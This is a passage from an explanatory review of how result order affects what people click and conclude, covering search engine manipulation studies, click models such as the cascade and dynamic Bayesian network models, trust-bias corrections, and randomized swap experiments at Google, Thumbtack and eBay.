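With a grid, order made no significant difference to any of these measures. Students with a grid did about as well as students with a well-ranked list, and better than students with a poorly ranked one. A grid may therefore protect people against a poor ranking without making them do much worse when the ranking is good.

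The reason the grid worked is less clear. Nobody told the students how it was ordered, so they had no obvious rank to trust. Most also read it in no clear sequence by row or column, which would have spread their attention more evenly. Kammerer and Gerjets expect the benefit to shrink if users learn that the top left cell holds the best result, or if the grid is much larger. The nine items in this grid were easy to take in, but several hundred would presumably need some order.

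### Does order change what people conclude?

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) argued that search rankings favouring one side shift people's opinions as well as their clicks. From five experiments in two countries, they concluded that biased rankings could move the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and that the bias could be disguised so that people showed no awareness of it.

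The 20% figure is the increase in the number of people who support the favoured candidate, as a share of those who supported that candidate before searching. If 50 of 100 undecided voters lean towards a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, the measure is 20%, although the net shift is only a tenth of the group.

In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) closely repeated the experiment on three subjects other than elections. They recruited 1,137 US residents online in 2016 and screened out anyone with strong opinions on the subject. Participants read a short summary of each side, gave their opinion, searched for up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine and gave their opinion again. For each subject, everyone could reach the same 30 real web pages. A third saw the pages ordered from most to least favourable to one view,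 a third saw the opposite order and a third saw the two sides alternate.

| Subject | People shown a biased order | Held the favoured view before | Held it after | Increase as reported | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is useful or dangerous | 246 | 124 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 |
| Whether fracking is helpful or dangerous | 286 | 136 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 |
| Whether people are born gay or choose to be | 252 | 135 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 |

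The last column is about half the reported figure, because about half the participants already held the favoured view. A net shift of 10 to 15 people in every hundred after one search is still considerable. The content of the pages also changed people's views. In the fracking experiment, the group that saw alternating results also became more critical, and the group shown critical pages first moved much further than the group shown favourable pages first.

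Noticing the bias may not protect people. Between 29% and 50% of those shown a biased order in the three experiments noticed it. Epstein and Li report that in one of the 2015 experiments, the 8.6% who recognised the bias shifted further than everyone else. They may have read more closely, so this doesn't show that a warning would backfire.

Epstein and Li say that researchers have fully or partly replicated the effect many times. Eight of the 15 works they cite for this are Epstein's own, and some of the others are about different topics, such as rating platforms.

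Other studies have found limits to this effect. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), participants searched lists ordered to be as one-sided or as balanced as possible. The bias of the order helped predict how much their opinions changed, but only when they clicked through to the articles. People who choose to click may differ from those who don't, so this is weaker evidence than a purely randomized comparison. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) studied people who already had opinions on a debated topic. Those who saw biased results tended to read more material opposing their view and to interact less with the page, and 19% of participants abandoned the search. Findings about undecided people may therefore not apply to people with firm views.

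In *America's Digital Shield*, Epstein (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes in the 2016 presidential election and could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024 if nobody monitored it. The experiments alone can't support these figures. They measured opinions immediately after a single search, among people without strong views, using lists sorted from one extreme to the other. Estimating the effect on a real election would also require knowing how slanted the real results were, how many undecided voters saw them and how long any change lasted as those voters read and heard other things. Epstein and Li acknowledge that they did not measure long-term effects, though they suspect that repeated exposure would make the effect larger.

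The opinion experiments also leave open whether people trusted the order or just read what came first. Epstein and Li favour trust. They think people learn from thousands of simple factual searches that the top result is usually right, and carry this habit over to questions without a settled answer. But the first four pages of a one-sided list all argue for the same side, so someone who reads them could be persuaded without thinking about their rank. The finding that order mattered only for people who opened the articles fits this simpler account. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having everyone read the same pages in the same sequence and changing only the rank displayed beside each one.

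## Models that separate looking from choosing

Researchers use click models to estimate from clicks where people looked. A click model is a simple description of how people read a list, and researchers find the parameter values that best reproduce the clicks. Click models differ mainly in the rule for whether a person examines the next item.

### Examination times appeal

In the position-based model, the examination probability depends only on an item's rank. The chance that a person chooses the item once they have examined it, called its appeal here, depends only on the item. As before, the click rate is the product of the two:

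click rate = examination probability at that rank × appeal of the item

| Rank | Examination probability | Appeal | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

In this invented example, the items at ranks 2 and 3 get the same number of clicks, although the item at rank 3 is twice as appealing. If the examination probabilities are known, dividing each click rate by them corrects for this, giving 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.3 for rank 2 and 0.18 / 0.3 = 0.6 for rank 3. Each click at rank 3 then counts as three and a third clicks. Researchers call this inverse propensity scoring, where "propensity" means the examination probability.

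The correction is right on average but can be far off in a small log, because a few clicks from low ranks carry a lot of weight. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, warns that a search engine that learns this way from limited data may end up with a worse ranking than it already had. The correction also depends on accurate examination probabilities. If the probability at rank 3 were 0.3 but a researcher put it at 0.2, the item's appeal would come out as 0.9 instead of 0.6.

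To estimate how likely users are to examine each rank, researchers use clicks on items that have appeared at several ranks, ideally in random order. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, point out that the average click rate at each rank makes attention appear to fall faster than it does, because search engines put better pages higher up.

A more basic problem is that the position-based model does not account for the other results in the list. Suppose two results are equally relevant, and a searcher clicks the upper one, finds what they need and leaves. The lower result gets no click, partly because of its rank and partly because the upper one met the searcher's need. If the upper result had been useless, the searcher would probably have gone on to the lower one.

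### Reading down until something satisfies

In the cascade model, whether a person looks at an item depends on how they responded to the items above it. The person starts at the top, judges each item in turn, clicks the first one that seems good enough and never returns to the list. The chance of a click on an item is therefore the chance that the person finds it good enough multiplied by the chance that they passed over everything above it.

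With the same three items as before, the click rates would be 0.30 at rank 1, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 at rank 2, and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.29 at rank 3. The model needs no separate figure for attention at each rank, because the items determine how many people keep reading. If the top item had an appeal of 0.9, only a tenth of people would reach rank 2.

Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008) tested this idea in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* by changing the order of results on a major search engine and observing how clicks changed. They compared four explanations. People might look at every result and choose on merit, so that position made no difference; some people might click the top result whatever it was; attention might decline with rank, as in the position-based model; or people might follow the cascade. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression that combined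 an effect for the page with an effect for its rank.

The cascade model best explained clicks near the top, and neither indiscriminate clicking on rank 1 nor a simple decline in attention fitted the data well. Further down the page, the most accurate model assumed that position made no difference, according to the blog post *Papers from WSDM 2008 on click position bias and social bookmark data* (2007). Craswell and colleagues suggested "two modes of results viewing", in which people click the first good result they see near the top, but if they find none there, look over all the results before clicking.

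This agrees fairly well with the Cornell recordings, in which students looked at the results in the lower half of the page roughly equally once they had scrolled. But those recordings contradict the cascade model taken literally, which says that nobody looks below the result they click. The Cornell students had looked at rank 2 before 57% of their clicks on rank 1. The model may predict clicks well because people usually settle on the first good result, even if they glance at the next one before clicking.

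### Allowing for more clicks and for giving up

The cascade model also can't account for a search with two clicks, and it implies that anyone who clicks nothing has read the whole list. Two later models relax these assumptions.

In the user browsing model, people can click several results and can skip a result without examining it. The chance that they examine a result depends on its rank and its distance below their last click. Someone who has just clicked rank 3 will very probably look at rank 4, but someone who has clicked none of the first seven results may well have given up before rank 8, after a long run of unattractive snippets. Earlier clicks affect examination in this model, but the quality of the clicked pages does not.

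The dynamic Bayesian network model, which Chapelle and Zhang developed at Yahoo, assumes that a person reads results from the top and clicks each one they examine with a probability equal to its appeal. The clicked page satisfies them with some probability, and if it does, they stop. If they don't click, or the page doesn't satisfy them, they go on to the next result with a fixed probability called perseverance, and otherwise abandon the search.

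Suppose the top result has an appeal of 0.5, its page satisfies 60% of those who click, and perseverance is 0.9. Then 30% of people leave satisfied, and 90% of the other 70% continue, so 63% examine rank 2. If the top result instead has an appeal of 0.95 and satisfies 95% of those who click, only about 9% examine rank 2. The cascade model is the special case in which every click satisfies the user and unsatisfied users always continue.

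The model thus separates how good a page looks in the list from how good it turns out to be. Chapelle and Zhang multiply appeal by satisfaction to estimate a page's actual relevance. These estimates differed from professional editors' judgments about which of two pages was better in 20% of cases. One reason was that people clicked on names they knew. For "travel insurance", they favoured large insurers over small specialist firms that the editors considered more relevant.

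Chapelle and Zhang tested the models on 58 million search sessions from the UK. For each page that had appeared both at rank 1 and lower down, they fitted each model to the sessions in which the page was lower, then predicted how often people would click it at rank 1. The dynamic Bayesian network was the most accurate. The cascade model beat the position-based model and roughly matched the logistic regression, in line with the earlier experiment.

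The position-based model and the logistic regression made surprisingly large errors on queries with very many sessions. For example, people who searched for "myspace" in the UK normally saw MySpace's British page at rank 1. When the main page, www.myspace.com, appeared there instead, 97% of people clicked it, but only 11% did when it was at rank 2, below the British page. On average, a page got about twice as many clicks at rank 1 as at rank 2, so the regression predicted a click rate of 21% for the main page at rank 1. The dynamic Bayesian network predicted 95%, because it could attribute the low click rate at rank 2 to the excellent page above. Chapelle and Zhang did not formally test the user browsing model, but in preliminary experiments it had the same difficulty as the position-based model.

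Researchers had noticed that clicks fall off faster down the list when people are looking for a particular site, and some used a separate attention curve for such queries. Chapelle and Zhang argue that this happens because the top result for such a query is usually excellent, so few people need to go further, and not because of the type of query itself. If they are right, an attention curve partly reflects how good the ranking was, and a curve measured on a very good search engine will understate how far people read in a worse list.

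A perseverance of 0.9 gave the best predictions. At that rate, about 39% of searchers who found nothing satisfying would reach rank 10. This figure is uncertain, because the predictions were only slightly worse when Chapelle and Zhang assumed that nobody gave up. They also used one value for everyone and discarded the roughly 3% of sessions in which people clicked results out of order. In their model, only a click can satisfy a searcher, so someone who reads the answer in a snippet or an AI summary appears to have given up.

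### When rank changes the judgement

All these models assume that rank has no further influence once a person examines an item, so they account for examination bias but not trust bias. If people do judge high-ranked snippets more generously, fitting such a model to clicks may underestimate how often people look at lower items.

*Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2019) added trust to the position-based model. In this version, the probability that a person perceives an examined item as relevant depends on both its true relevance and its rank. People sometimes click irrelevant items, and they do so more often near the top.

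The formula needs three numbers for each rank. Let *e* be the examination probability. Let *h* be the chance that a person who examines a relevant item perceives it as relevant, and *f* the chance that they perceive an irrelevant item as relevant. If *r* is the chance that the item really is relevant, then

click rate = *e* × [*h* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)]

The first term in the brackets covers justified clicks and the second covers mistaken ones. Collecting the parts that contain *r* gives

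click rate = *e*(*h* − *f*) × *r* + *ef*

The click rate is now relevance times one number, plus a second number. An item that is never relevant still has a click rate of *ef* because of its position in the list, whereas it would get no clicks in the simple position-based model.

Suppose everyone examines rank 1 and 30% of people examine rank 3. Suppose also that *h* is 0.9 at every rank, but *f* is 0.4 at rank 1 and 0.1 at rank 3. The click rate is then 0.5*r* + 0.4 at rank 1 and 0.24*r* + 0.03 at rank 3. The table compares a weak item at rank 1 with an item at rank 3 that is relevant twice as often.

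| | Item at rank 1 | Item at rank 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True relevance | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Click rate | 0.50 | 0.126 |
| Click rate divided by examination probability | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Click rate minus the added part, divided by the multiplier | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Dividing by the examination probability narrows the gap in clicks but leaves the weaker item ahead. No other fixed divisor would solve the problem, because the right divisor depends on the relevance we are trying to estimate. At rank 1, an item that is always relevant has a click rate of 0.9 and needs a divisor of 0.9, while the item in the table needs 2.5. An item that is never relevant would still have a click rate of 0.4 there, which no divisor can reduce to zero.

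*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proves this in general and proposes the remedy in the last row of the table, which is to subtract *ef* from the click rate and then divide by *e*(*h* − *f*). This is called an affine correction, after the mathematical term for scaling and shifting.

The correction also works on individual searches, although it can give values above 1 or below 0. At rank 1 in the example, a click counts as (1 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 1.2 and a missing click as (0 − 0.4) / 0.5 = −0.8. The item in the table gets a click in half of searches, so the average is 0.2, which is its true relevance. A missing click counts heavily against an item at rank 1 because people readily click there. At rank 3, where most people never look, a missing click counts as only −0.125.

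### When the numbers are uncertain

The affine correction removes the bias only if its parameter values are right. If a researcher thought that *f* at rank 1 was 0.3 instead of 0.4, the weak item's relevance would come out as 0.33 instead of 0.20. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov show in *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) that logging more searches does not remove this kind of error. The estimation is also circular, because researchers need good estimates of relevance to work out the bias, and vice versa.

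Vardasbi and colleagues try to separate relevance from examination by grouping items that people are equally likely to examine, such as all the items at rank 3, so that differences in click rate within a group can't come from examination. They then look for a cluster of higher click rates for relevant items and a cluster of lower ones for irrelevant items. In tests with simulated clicks, this method did as well as the affine correction or better, and its performance dropped less when the simulated users behaved differently from the assumed model. The method requires the two clusters to be distinct, which seems more plausible for a homepage than for a page that is somewhat useful to some people.

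Correcting for trust as well as examination can improve a ranking, though the known gains are modest. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Gong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate sources of bias in clicks. On a standard set of search data with both biases present, its method scored 0.740 out of a maximum of 1 for ranking quality, compared with 0.715 for a method that corrects only for examination. When only position bias was present, its method scored 0.756 and the best alternative scored 0.751.

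Most click models estimate each quantity as a single number, with no indication of how far off it might be. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis represent each examination probability and each item's relevance as a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. The curve is set by its average and a confidence value that controls how narrow it is. With an average of 0.3 and a confidence of 10, the typical deviation from the average is about 0.14, so the true value could easily be 0.2 or 0.4. With a confidence of 1,000, the deviation is about 0.014. The model learns one examination curve for each rank, and a neural network predicts each item's relevance curve from its features, even for items nobody has seen yet.

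They simulated 100,000 searches on each of two datasets, with five results per page and examination probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The best version of their method produced curves centred near these true values. A conventional model, which gives a single estimate for each probability, underestimated the first three and predicted new clicks less accurately. When they used the new model to predict how many clicks differently ordered lists would receive, most of the curves covered the correct number, but a few clearly missed it.

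The widths of the curves are harder to trust than their centres. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis show that their training procedure, if run to its theoretical end, would shrink every curve to a single point, however little evidence there was. They treat the widths as a useful approximation and could check them only by eye. The simulated users also followed the position-based model exactly, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method works with trust bias or with users who stop when satisfied.

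The model treats uncertainty about examination and uncertainty about relevance as independent, so its two curves can't show that a higher value for one would require a lower value for the other. In the invented log, 90 clicks from 900 searches could mean an examination probability of 0.5 and an appeal of 0.2, or 0.67 and 0.15. The curves also allow 0.67 and 0.2, even though that combination would give 120 clicks.

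### A reviewer who must decide every case

Many of these assumptions fail for a reviewer who has to record a decision on every case. Suppose the analyst with 400 reports and time for 60 opens reports in order and marks each one "pursue" or "dismiss".

In the position-based model, the probability of examination declines gradually with rank, but for this analyst it is 1 for the first 60 reports and 0 for the other 340. The standard correction divides by this probability, so it changes nothing for the first 60 and is undefined for the rest. The analyst's record is more informative than a click log in one respect, because "dismiss" is a judgement, whereas a missing click may mean that nobody looked. But an analyst can open a report and barely read it. If rank 2 gets five minutes and rank 50 gets twenty seconds, a record of decisions alone won't show the difference.

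The cascade and dynamic Bayesian network models don't fit the analyst, because in them stopping depends on what a person has already found. The analyst stops when the shift ends, so how far down the list the analyst gets depends on how long each report takes. The models suit a fingerprint examiner with a candidate list somewhat better, where the rules allow the examiner to stop after finding a match.

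In some of these models, earlier items affect whether a person looks at the next one, but none of the models include an effect on how the person judges it. That assumption is doubtful for someone who has just dismissed twenty reports in a row.

The trust formula carries over best. If the analyst must decide on every report, *e* equals 1 and the share marked "pursue" is (*h* − *f*) × *r* + *f*, which could make trust easier to measure. But when the analyst works down from the top, *h* and *f* may also change with rank because of tiredness, which would appear in the formula as a change in trust.

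Some methods for improving a search engine mathematically guarantee that the new ranking will be no worse than the old one. Gupta notes that such guarantees fail if real users don't behave as the click model assumes. An organisation that used web click models to retrain its queue on analysts' decisions would run the same risk.

The organisation would also have trouble estimating the numbers, because an analyst usually sees a report once, at the rank the software gave it, whereas a search engine may show the same page thousands of times at several ranks. To separate the effect of rank from the quality of the reports, the organisation would have to change the order on purpose or give the same reports to different analysts at different ranks.

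## Measuring attention by rank with randomized orders

To measure how much rank matters, researchers randomly assign the same items to different ranks. If clicks differ between two ranks, the cause must be the rank, because neither rank has better items on average. Randomizing makes a list worse for the people using it, so companies do as little of it as they can. Researchers have also tried to measure the effect of rank using changes in order that happened for other reasons.

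### What a random move measures

Suppose a search engine tosses a coin for each search and, on heads, moves its top result down to rank 4. People click these results 24% of the time at rank 1 and 6% of the time at rank 4. A coin decided which results moved, so their average appeal is the same at both ranks. In the position-based model, where examination and appeal multiply, it cancels out when we divide one click rate by the other:

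0.06 / 0.24 = examination probability at rank 4 / examination probability at rank 1 = 0.25

People are a quarter as likely to examine rank 4 as rank 1. This ratio, called the relative examination of rank 4, equals the examination probability only if everyone examines rank 1. If 80% of people do, the examination probability at rank 4 is 20%. Search engines can correct their click data with the ratio alone, because multiplying all the corrections by the same number doesn't change which ranking comes out best.

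The calculation works only if trust bias is absent. Suppose everyone examines rank 1 and half of people examine rank 4, but those who examine the result at rank 4 think less of it because of its position and click only 12% of the time. The click rate at rank 4 is again 6% and the ratio is again 0.25, although the relative examination is 0.5. The experiment correctly measures the total effect of moving the result, but it can't separate the effect of fewer people looking from the effect of people judging the result less favorably.

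Trust also makes the ratio depend on which items the researchers moved. In the earlier example of the trust formula, the click rate was 0.5*r* + 0.4 at rank 1 and 0.24*r* + 0.03 at rank 3, where *r* is the item's relevance, and the relative examination of rank 3 was 0.3. Moving items with a relevance of 0.2 would give a ratio of 0.16, and items with a relevance of 0.8 would give 0.28. Without trust bias, both groups would give the same ratio. Researchers could therefore look for trust bias by comparing the ratios for good and poor items, if they had a measure of quality that didn't come from the same clicks.

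The ratio is also an average over people who may behave very differently, so a single curve for everyone may not describe any of them very well. Fang, Agarwal and Joachims (2019), in *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation*, think it implausible that people looking for a particular website read a list the same way as people exploring a broad topic. They use a neural network to predict different curves based on features of the query and the user.

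### Shuffling and swapping

The most direct way to measure attention by rank is to shuffle the top *N* results in a random sample of searches, as some experiments with hotel listings have done. Over many searches, the results at every rank have the same average appeal, so dividing the clicks at a rank by the clicks at rank 1 gives how often users examine that rank relative to rank 1. Each shuffled search provides information about all *N* ranks.

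In *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018) measured how much randomizing the order of results harms users' searches. At Google, they studied two services that people use to search their own email and stored files. They used mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the clicked result, so a click at rank 1 counts as 1 and a click at rank 4 counts as 0.25. They also tried swapping just two neighbouring results.

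| Change to the order | Email search | File search |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the top results | −13.9% (top 3) | −31.0% (top 5) |
| Exchange ranks 1 and 2 | −6.8% | −12.4% |
| Exchange ranks 2 and 3 | −0.6% | +3.8% |
| Exchange ranks 3 and 4 | +0.2% | +1.1% |
| Exchange ranks 4 and 5 | +0.4% | +0.4% |

Only the shuffles and the swaps of ranks 1 and 2 lowered the measure by a statistically significant amount. If people had clicked the same ranks regardless of which results were there, the measure would not have changed. The drops therefore also show that people still clicked good results after they were moved down the list, which makes sense when they are looking for a message or file they already know.

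Another weakness of shuffling is that people may notice it. Demsyn-Jones (2022), in *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine*, suggests that people who see an obviously random list may stop trusting the order, and might even examine a fixed number of items equally. The experiment would then measure how people read badly ordered lists. This worry is realistic, because students at Cornell and in Germany looked at more results when the order was reversed.

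A second design swaps the results at rank 1 and one other rank, *k*, in half of the searches. It estimates attention at rank *k* relative to rank 1 by dividing the top results' click rate at rank *k* by their click rate at rank 1. This compares every rank with rank 1 directly, but it puts a weak result at the top of the page when *k* is large. It may also exaggerate how many people reach rank *k* in the normal order, because people read further when the top result is poor.

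The design also uses data inefficiently. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* describes a test on a search engine for academic papers, which handled about 53,000 queries between May and August 2018. Half of them went to the exchange experiment, which spread them over 21 ranks, with only about 1,260 queries per rank. The resulting curve had wide margins of error.

Swapping neighbouring results disturbs the ranking less than shuffling the whole list. Researchers randomly swap ranks 1 and 2 in some searches, ranks 2 and 3 in others, and so on, and for each pair they calculate how much examination the lower rank gets relative to the higher one. Multiplying these ratios down the list gives each rank's examination relative to rank 1. If rank 2 gets 0.6 times the examination of rank 1, rank 3 gets 0.7 times that of rank 2, and rank 4 gets 0.8 times that of rank 3, then rank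 4 gets 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.34 times the examination of rank 1.

The errors in the ratios multiply too. If each of nine ratios has a typical random error of 5%, the figure for rank 10 has a typical error of about 15%. A consistent error grows faster. If trust bias makes every ratio 3% too low as a measure of examination, the figure for rank 10 is 24% too low.

Swapping one pair per search also provides data on only one ratio at a time. In *Ranker-agnostic Contextual Position Bias Estimation* (Barbany Mayor, Di Benedetto and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Amazon Music preferred to swap several pairs in the same list. For each list, they chose at random between the pairs that start at odd ranks (1 and 2, 3 and 4) and those that start at even ranks (2 and 3, 4 and 5). This way, about half of the data helps to estimate each ratio, but each list is further from its normal order.

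Wang and colleagues found that multiplying the ratios between neighbouring ranks gave nearly the same curve as shuffling. This supports the position-based model, because the two methods should disagree if the effect of rank depended strongly on which items were shown. However, they could compare the methods only on lists of three emails and lists of five files.

### One pair at a time in a marketplace

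Demsyn-Jones reports a larger experiment of this kind at Thumbtack, a website where people find plumbers, house cleaners and other professionals. The experiment measured contacts rather than clicks. A customer made a contact by choosing a professional, answering standard questions about the job and sending a message.

The site always showed the normal order to half of its traffic. For the other half, the software picked one of 11 pairs of ranks at random and swapped the two professionals if the list was long enough. Each swap affected at most 4.55% of traffic. Ten pairs were neighbouring ranks, from 1 and 2 to 10 and 11, and the last pair was 11 and 19. Contacts that far down were too rare for the company to compare neighbouring ranks, so it measured the total drop over most of the second page.

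Each exchange was so rare that the professionals at rank 8 were still better on average than those at rank 9, so comparing the two ranks directly would have mixed the effect of quality with that of position. Demsyn-Jones therefore calculated four contact rates for each pair. The figures below are invented.

| | Contact rate at rank 8 | Contact rate at rank 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals the software ranked 8th | 3.0% | 2.7% |
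| Professionals the software ranked 9th | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Sum | 5.0% | 4.5% |

Each column gives equal weight to both groups of professionals, so dividing 4.5 by 5.0 gives a ratio of 0.9 that reflects position alone. In the normal order, the contact rate would be 3.0% at rank 8 and 1.8% at rank 9. Attributing that whole difference to position would give a ratio of 0.6.

Demsyn-Jones reports the experiment's size as shares of traffic, not as a number of searches, and says only that it ran for an extended time. To plan the experiment, the company assumed that position caused half of the difference in contact rates between neighbouring ranks.

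The measured curve dropped steeply over the first few ranks and then more and more gently. Rank 10, at the bottom of the first page, did slightly better than rank 9. The curve dropped only slightly between ranks 11 and 19. Position mattered much less than the company had estimated from its earlier, non-randomized data, so it had been giving professionals at low ranks too much credit for each contact.

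The experiment reduced contacts and matches only slightly, if at all. The share of visitors who contacted at least one professional was 0.47% lower in the randomized half than in the other half, and the share who found a match was 0.46% lower. If 10% of visitors normally made a contact, 9.95% would have done so in the randomized half. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.09 and 0.14). Swapping ranks 1 and 2, the most harmful exchange, affected only about one in eleven of the randomized searches.

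It is less certain that the curve measures examination. The site recorded which professionals scrolled fully into view. Even among visitors who had at least ten on their screen at some point, contacts declined faster with rank than the company's estimate of quality did. Trust in the order could explain this, but so could scrolling too fast to read or a poor estimate of quality. The company later tested a ranking model that also corrected for trust, but kept the model with the simpler correction.

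The company used the curve to rebuild its ranking. A new model that corrected each professional's past contact rate for position increased the share of visitors making a contact by 1.6%. Another, which also corrected the contacts in its training data, added 0.7%, although that gain could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Both models included other changes, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the experiment.

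### Curves from other services

The curves from Google's personal search cover only three and five ranks, so they can be compared only with the steep top part of the marketplace curve. Researchers also scale each curve to its own rank 1, and contacting a plumber takes more commitment than clicking on an email. The curves therefore show how quickly responses decline on each service, but not whether marketplace customers look at more of a list than people searching their email.

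Aslanyan and Porwal (2019), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search*, estimated a much longer curve for shopping search, covering relative examination on eBay down to rank 500. They used natural changes in rank instead of randomizing the order. Listings on eBay often move as other items sell or new ones arrive, so the same item can appear at two ranks for the same query.

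Aslanyan and Porwal kept cases in which an item appeared at two ranks on the same day and got a click at one of them but not at the other. If clicks are fairly rare, the chance that the click came at the first of the two ranks is

examination at the first rank / (examination at the first rank + examination at the second rank)

The item's appeal cancels out because it was the same both times. If people examine rank 5 three times as often as rank 20, three quarters of these clicks should come at rank 5. The researchers fitted a curve to about 40,000 such cases from the desktop site. They excluded auctions and items whose price had changed, since a lower price might itself attract more clicks.

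On eBay's desktop site, examination declined smoothly with rank, and the page breaks after every 50 items had no visible effect. On phones, where items loaded 40 at a time, the curve was similar except for dips around ranks 25 and 65 and recoveries around ranks 40 and 80. Aslanyan and Porwal suggest that people scrolled quickly past the end of one batch and became interested again when the next one appeared. The marketplace curve also rose slightly at the end of a page, so rank alone doesn't determine attention there either. The eBay curves are less certain than the marketplace curve because the researchers tested their method on simulated clicks but had no randomized experiment to check the curves against.

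### Learning from past rankings

Search engines often change their ranking software or try two versions at once, which moves many results without deliberate shuffling. Using these moves to estimate the effect of rank is called intervention harvesting. Suppose a company assigns each search at random to one of three versions, two of which put a certain page at rank 1 while the third puts it at rank 2. The page then has a two-thirds chance of appearing at rank 1 and a one-third chance of appearing at rank 2, much as in a swap experiment with unequal odds. Researchers divide the clicks at each rank by the page's chance of appearing there, so that ranks where it appears more often don't get too much weight.

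The method combines data from many pages, using the position each version would have given each page, so nobody has to repeat the same query. But the choice of version must not depend on the query, which random assignment guarantees. Fang and colleagues point out that when a company replaces an old version with a new one, the method assumes that people search for much the same things before and after.

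*Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* describes an estimator that combines all pairs of ranks instead of using only neighbours or only pairs that include rank 1. On the search engine for academic papers, three versions of the ranking were about equally good but put only 7% of documents at the same rank. About 13,600 cases linked ranks 1 and 2, and about 2,000 linked ranks 1 and 10. The harvested curve mostly lay within the margin of error of the curve from the exchange experiment. With the same number of queries, it had a much narrower margin of error, and producing it did not make the search results worse.

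The method also did well in a harder test on Google Drive, where two versions of the ranking gave identical top-five lists for 75% of queries. From about 878,000 queries, the researchers got a curve close to the one from swapping neighbouring results. The comparison is imperfect because the swap experiment ran at a different time and on a different version of the ranking.

Barbany Mayor and colleagues object that harvesting requires a company to maintain several ranking systems whose rankings differ enough, and to record what each would have shown. A company with only one system, or with old logs from an unknown one, can't use this method.

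Wang and colleagues proposed an alternative for such cases, called regression-based expectation-maximization. It starts with a guess at the examination probability of each rank and the relevance of each item, then uses these guesses to estimate the chance that a person who didn't click an item had examined it. If the examination probability is 0.5 and the relevance is 0.2, the chance of no click is 0.9, and the chance that the person examined the item and rejected it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The chance that someone who didn't click had examined the item is therefore 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%. The method averages these chances at each rank to update the examination probabilities, updates the relevance estimates in a similar way, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The regression part predicts relevance from an item's features, so the method can learn from items that appear only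 once.

The method's weakness is that it relies on a model to predict how good each item is. If the model underestimates the top items, it will attribute their extra clicks to their rank. On Google Drive, the curve from this method was far from the one from the exchanges, though still better than raw click rates. On eBay, its estimates were generally higher than those from items that changed rank, but there was no randomized result to check them against.

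### When items never change rank

For models that add a score for rank to a score for relevance, Hager and colleagues (2025) give a precise condition for when the two can be separated using logged data. The condition uses a graph with a dot for each rank and a line between two dots if at least one item has appeared at both ranks. If the lines connect all the dots, directly or through other ranks, enough data will determine the attention curve up to its overall scale.

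If items move around within ranks 1 to 10 and within ranks 11 to 20 but never cross between the two groups, the log can be used to compare rank 12 with rank 15, but not to compare either with rank 1. The marketplace closed this gap by swapping items between ranks 10 and 11. But its experiment left ranks 12 to 18 unconnected, so any values for them have to be interpolated linearly between ranks 11 and 19.

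When no item moves, how well similar items can stand in for identical ones depends on how flexible the model is. Hager and colleagues prove that the model's errors at two ranks can differ by at most

2 × *L* × the distance between the items' features

where *L* is the fastest rate at which the model's relevance score can change as the features change. Suppose the closest pair of items at two ranks are 0.1 apart. For a rigid model with an *L* of 1, the errors can differ by at most 0.2. For a very flexible model with an *L* of 20, the limit is 4, which on the scale these models use is the difference between a click rate of 50% and one of 98%. A flexible model can thus explain the same clicks by giving two nearly identical items very different relevance scores. Ma credits Fris and Hager (2026), as well as this earlier work, with showing that flexible models may identify neither relevance nor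 examination without swaps or enough overlap.

A better search engine makes the problem worse. If it sorts results strictly by their features, the items at rank 1 look quite different from those at rank 10, so there is less overlap to learn from. Hager and colleagues also found that a good ranking does no further harm if the model describes users correctly. But the ranking can amplify the model's errors if they are larger for the kinds of items that tend to rank high.

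### The evidence from Baidu

Researchers usually test these corrections on clicks simulated under rules they chose themselves. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, used real clicks from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The full dataset covers 1.2 billion searches from April 2022. They estimated the effect of rank from a sample of about 1.8 million, using three forms of harvesting and expectation-maximization. All four methods produced similar curves, with examination concentrated near the top.

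The researchers then trained ranking models on the clicks, with and without a correction for position. They tested the models on 6,985 queries whose results experts had rated. The score below is higher when results the experts rated highly are near the top. A random order scores about 6.7.

| What the model learned from | Correction for position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One result at a time | None | 7.25 |
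| One result at a time | Separate scores for rank and relevance | 7.46 |
| One result at a time | Inverse propensity scoring | 6.30 |
| Whole lists | None | 8.48 |
| Whole lists | Inverse propensity scoring | 7.45 |
| Whole lists | Joint estimate of relevance and examination | 7.80 |

The best model had no correction, and one of the corrected models did worse than a random order. In another set of smaller models, the corrections made little difference. Yet the corrections reliably improved predictions of what people would click. A simple formula that counts matching words agreed with the experts better than any model trained on clicks.

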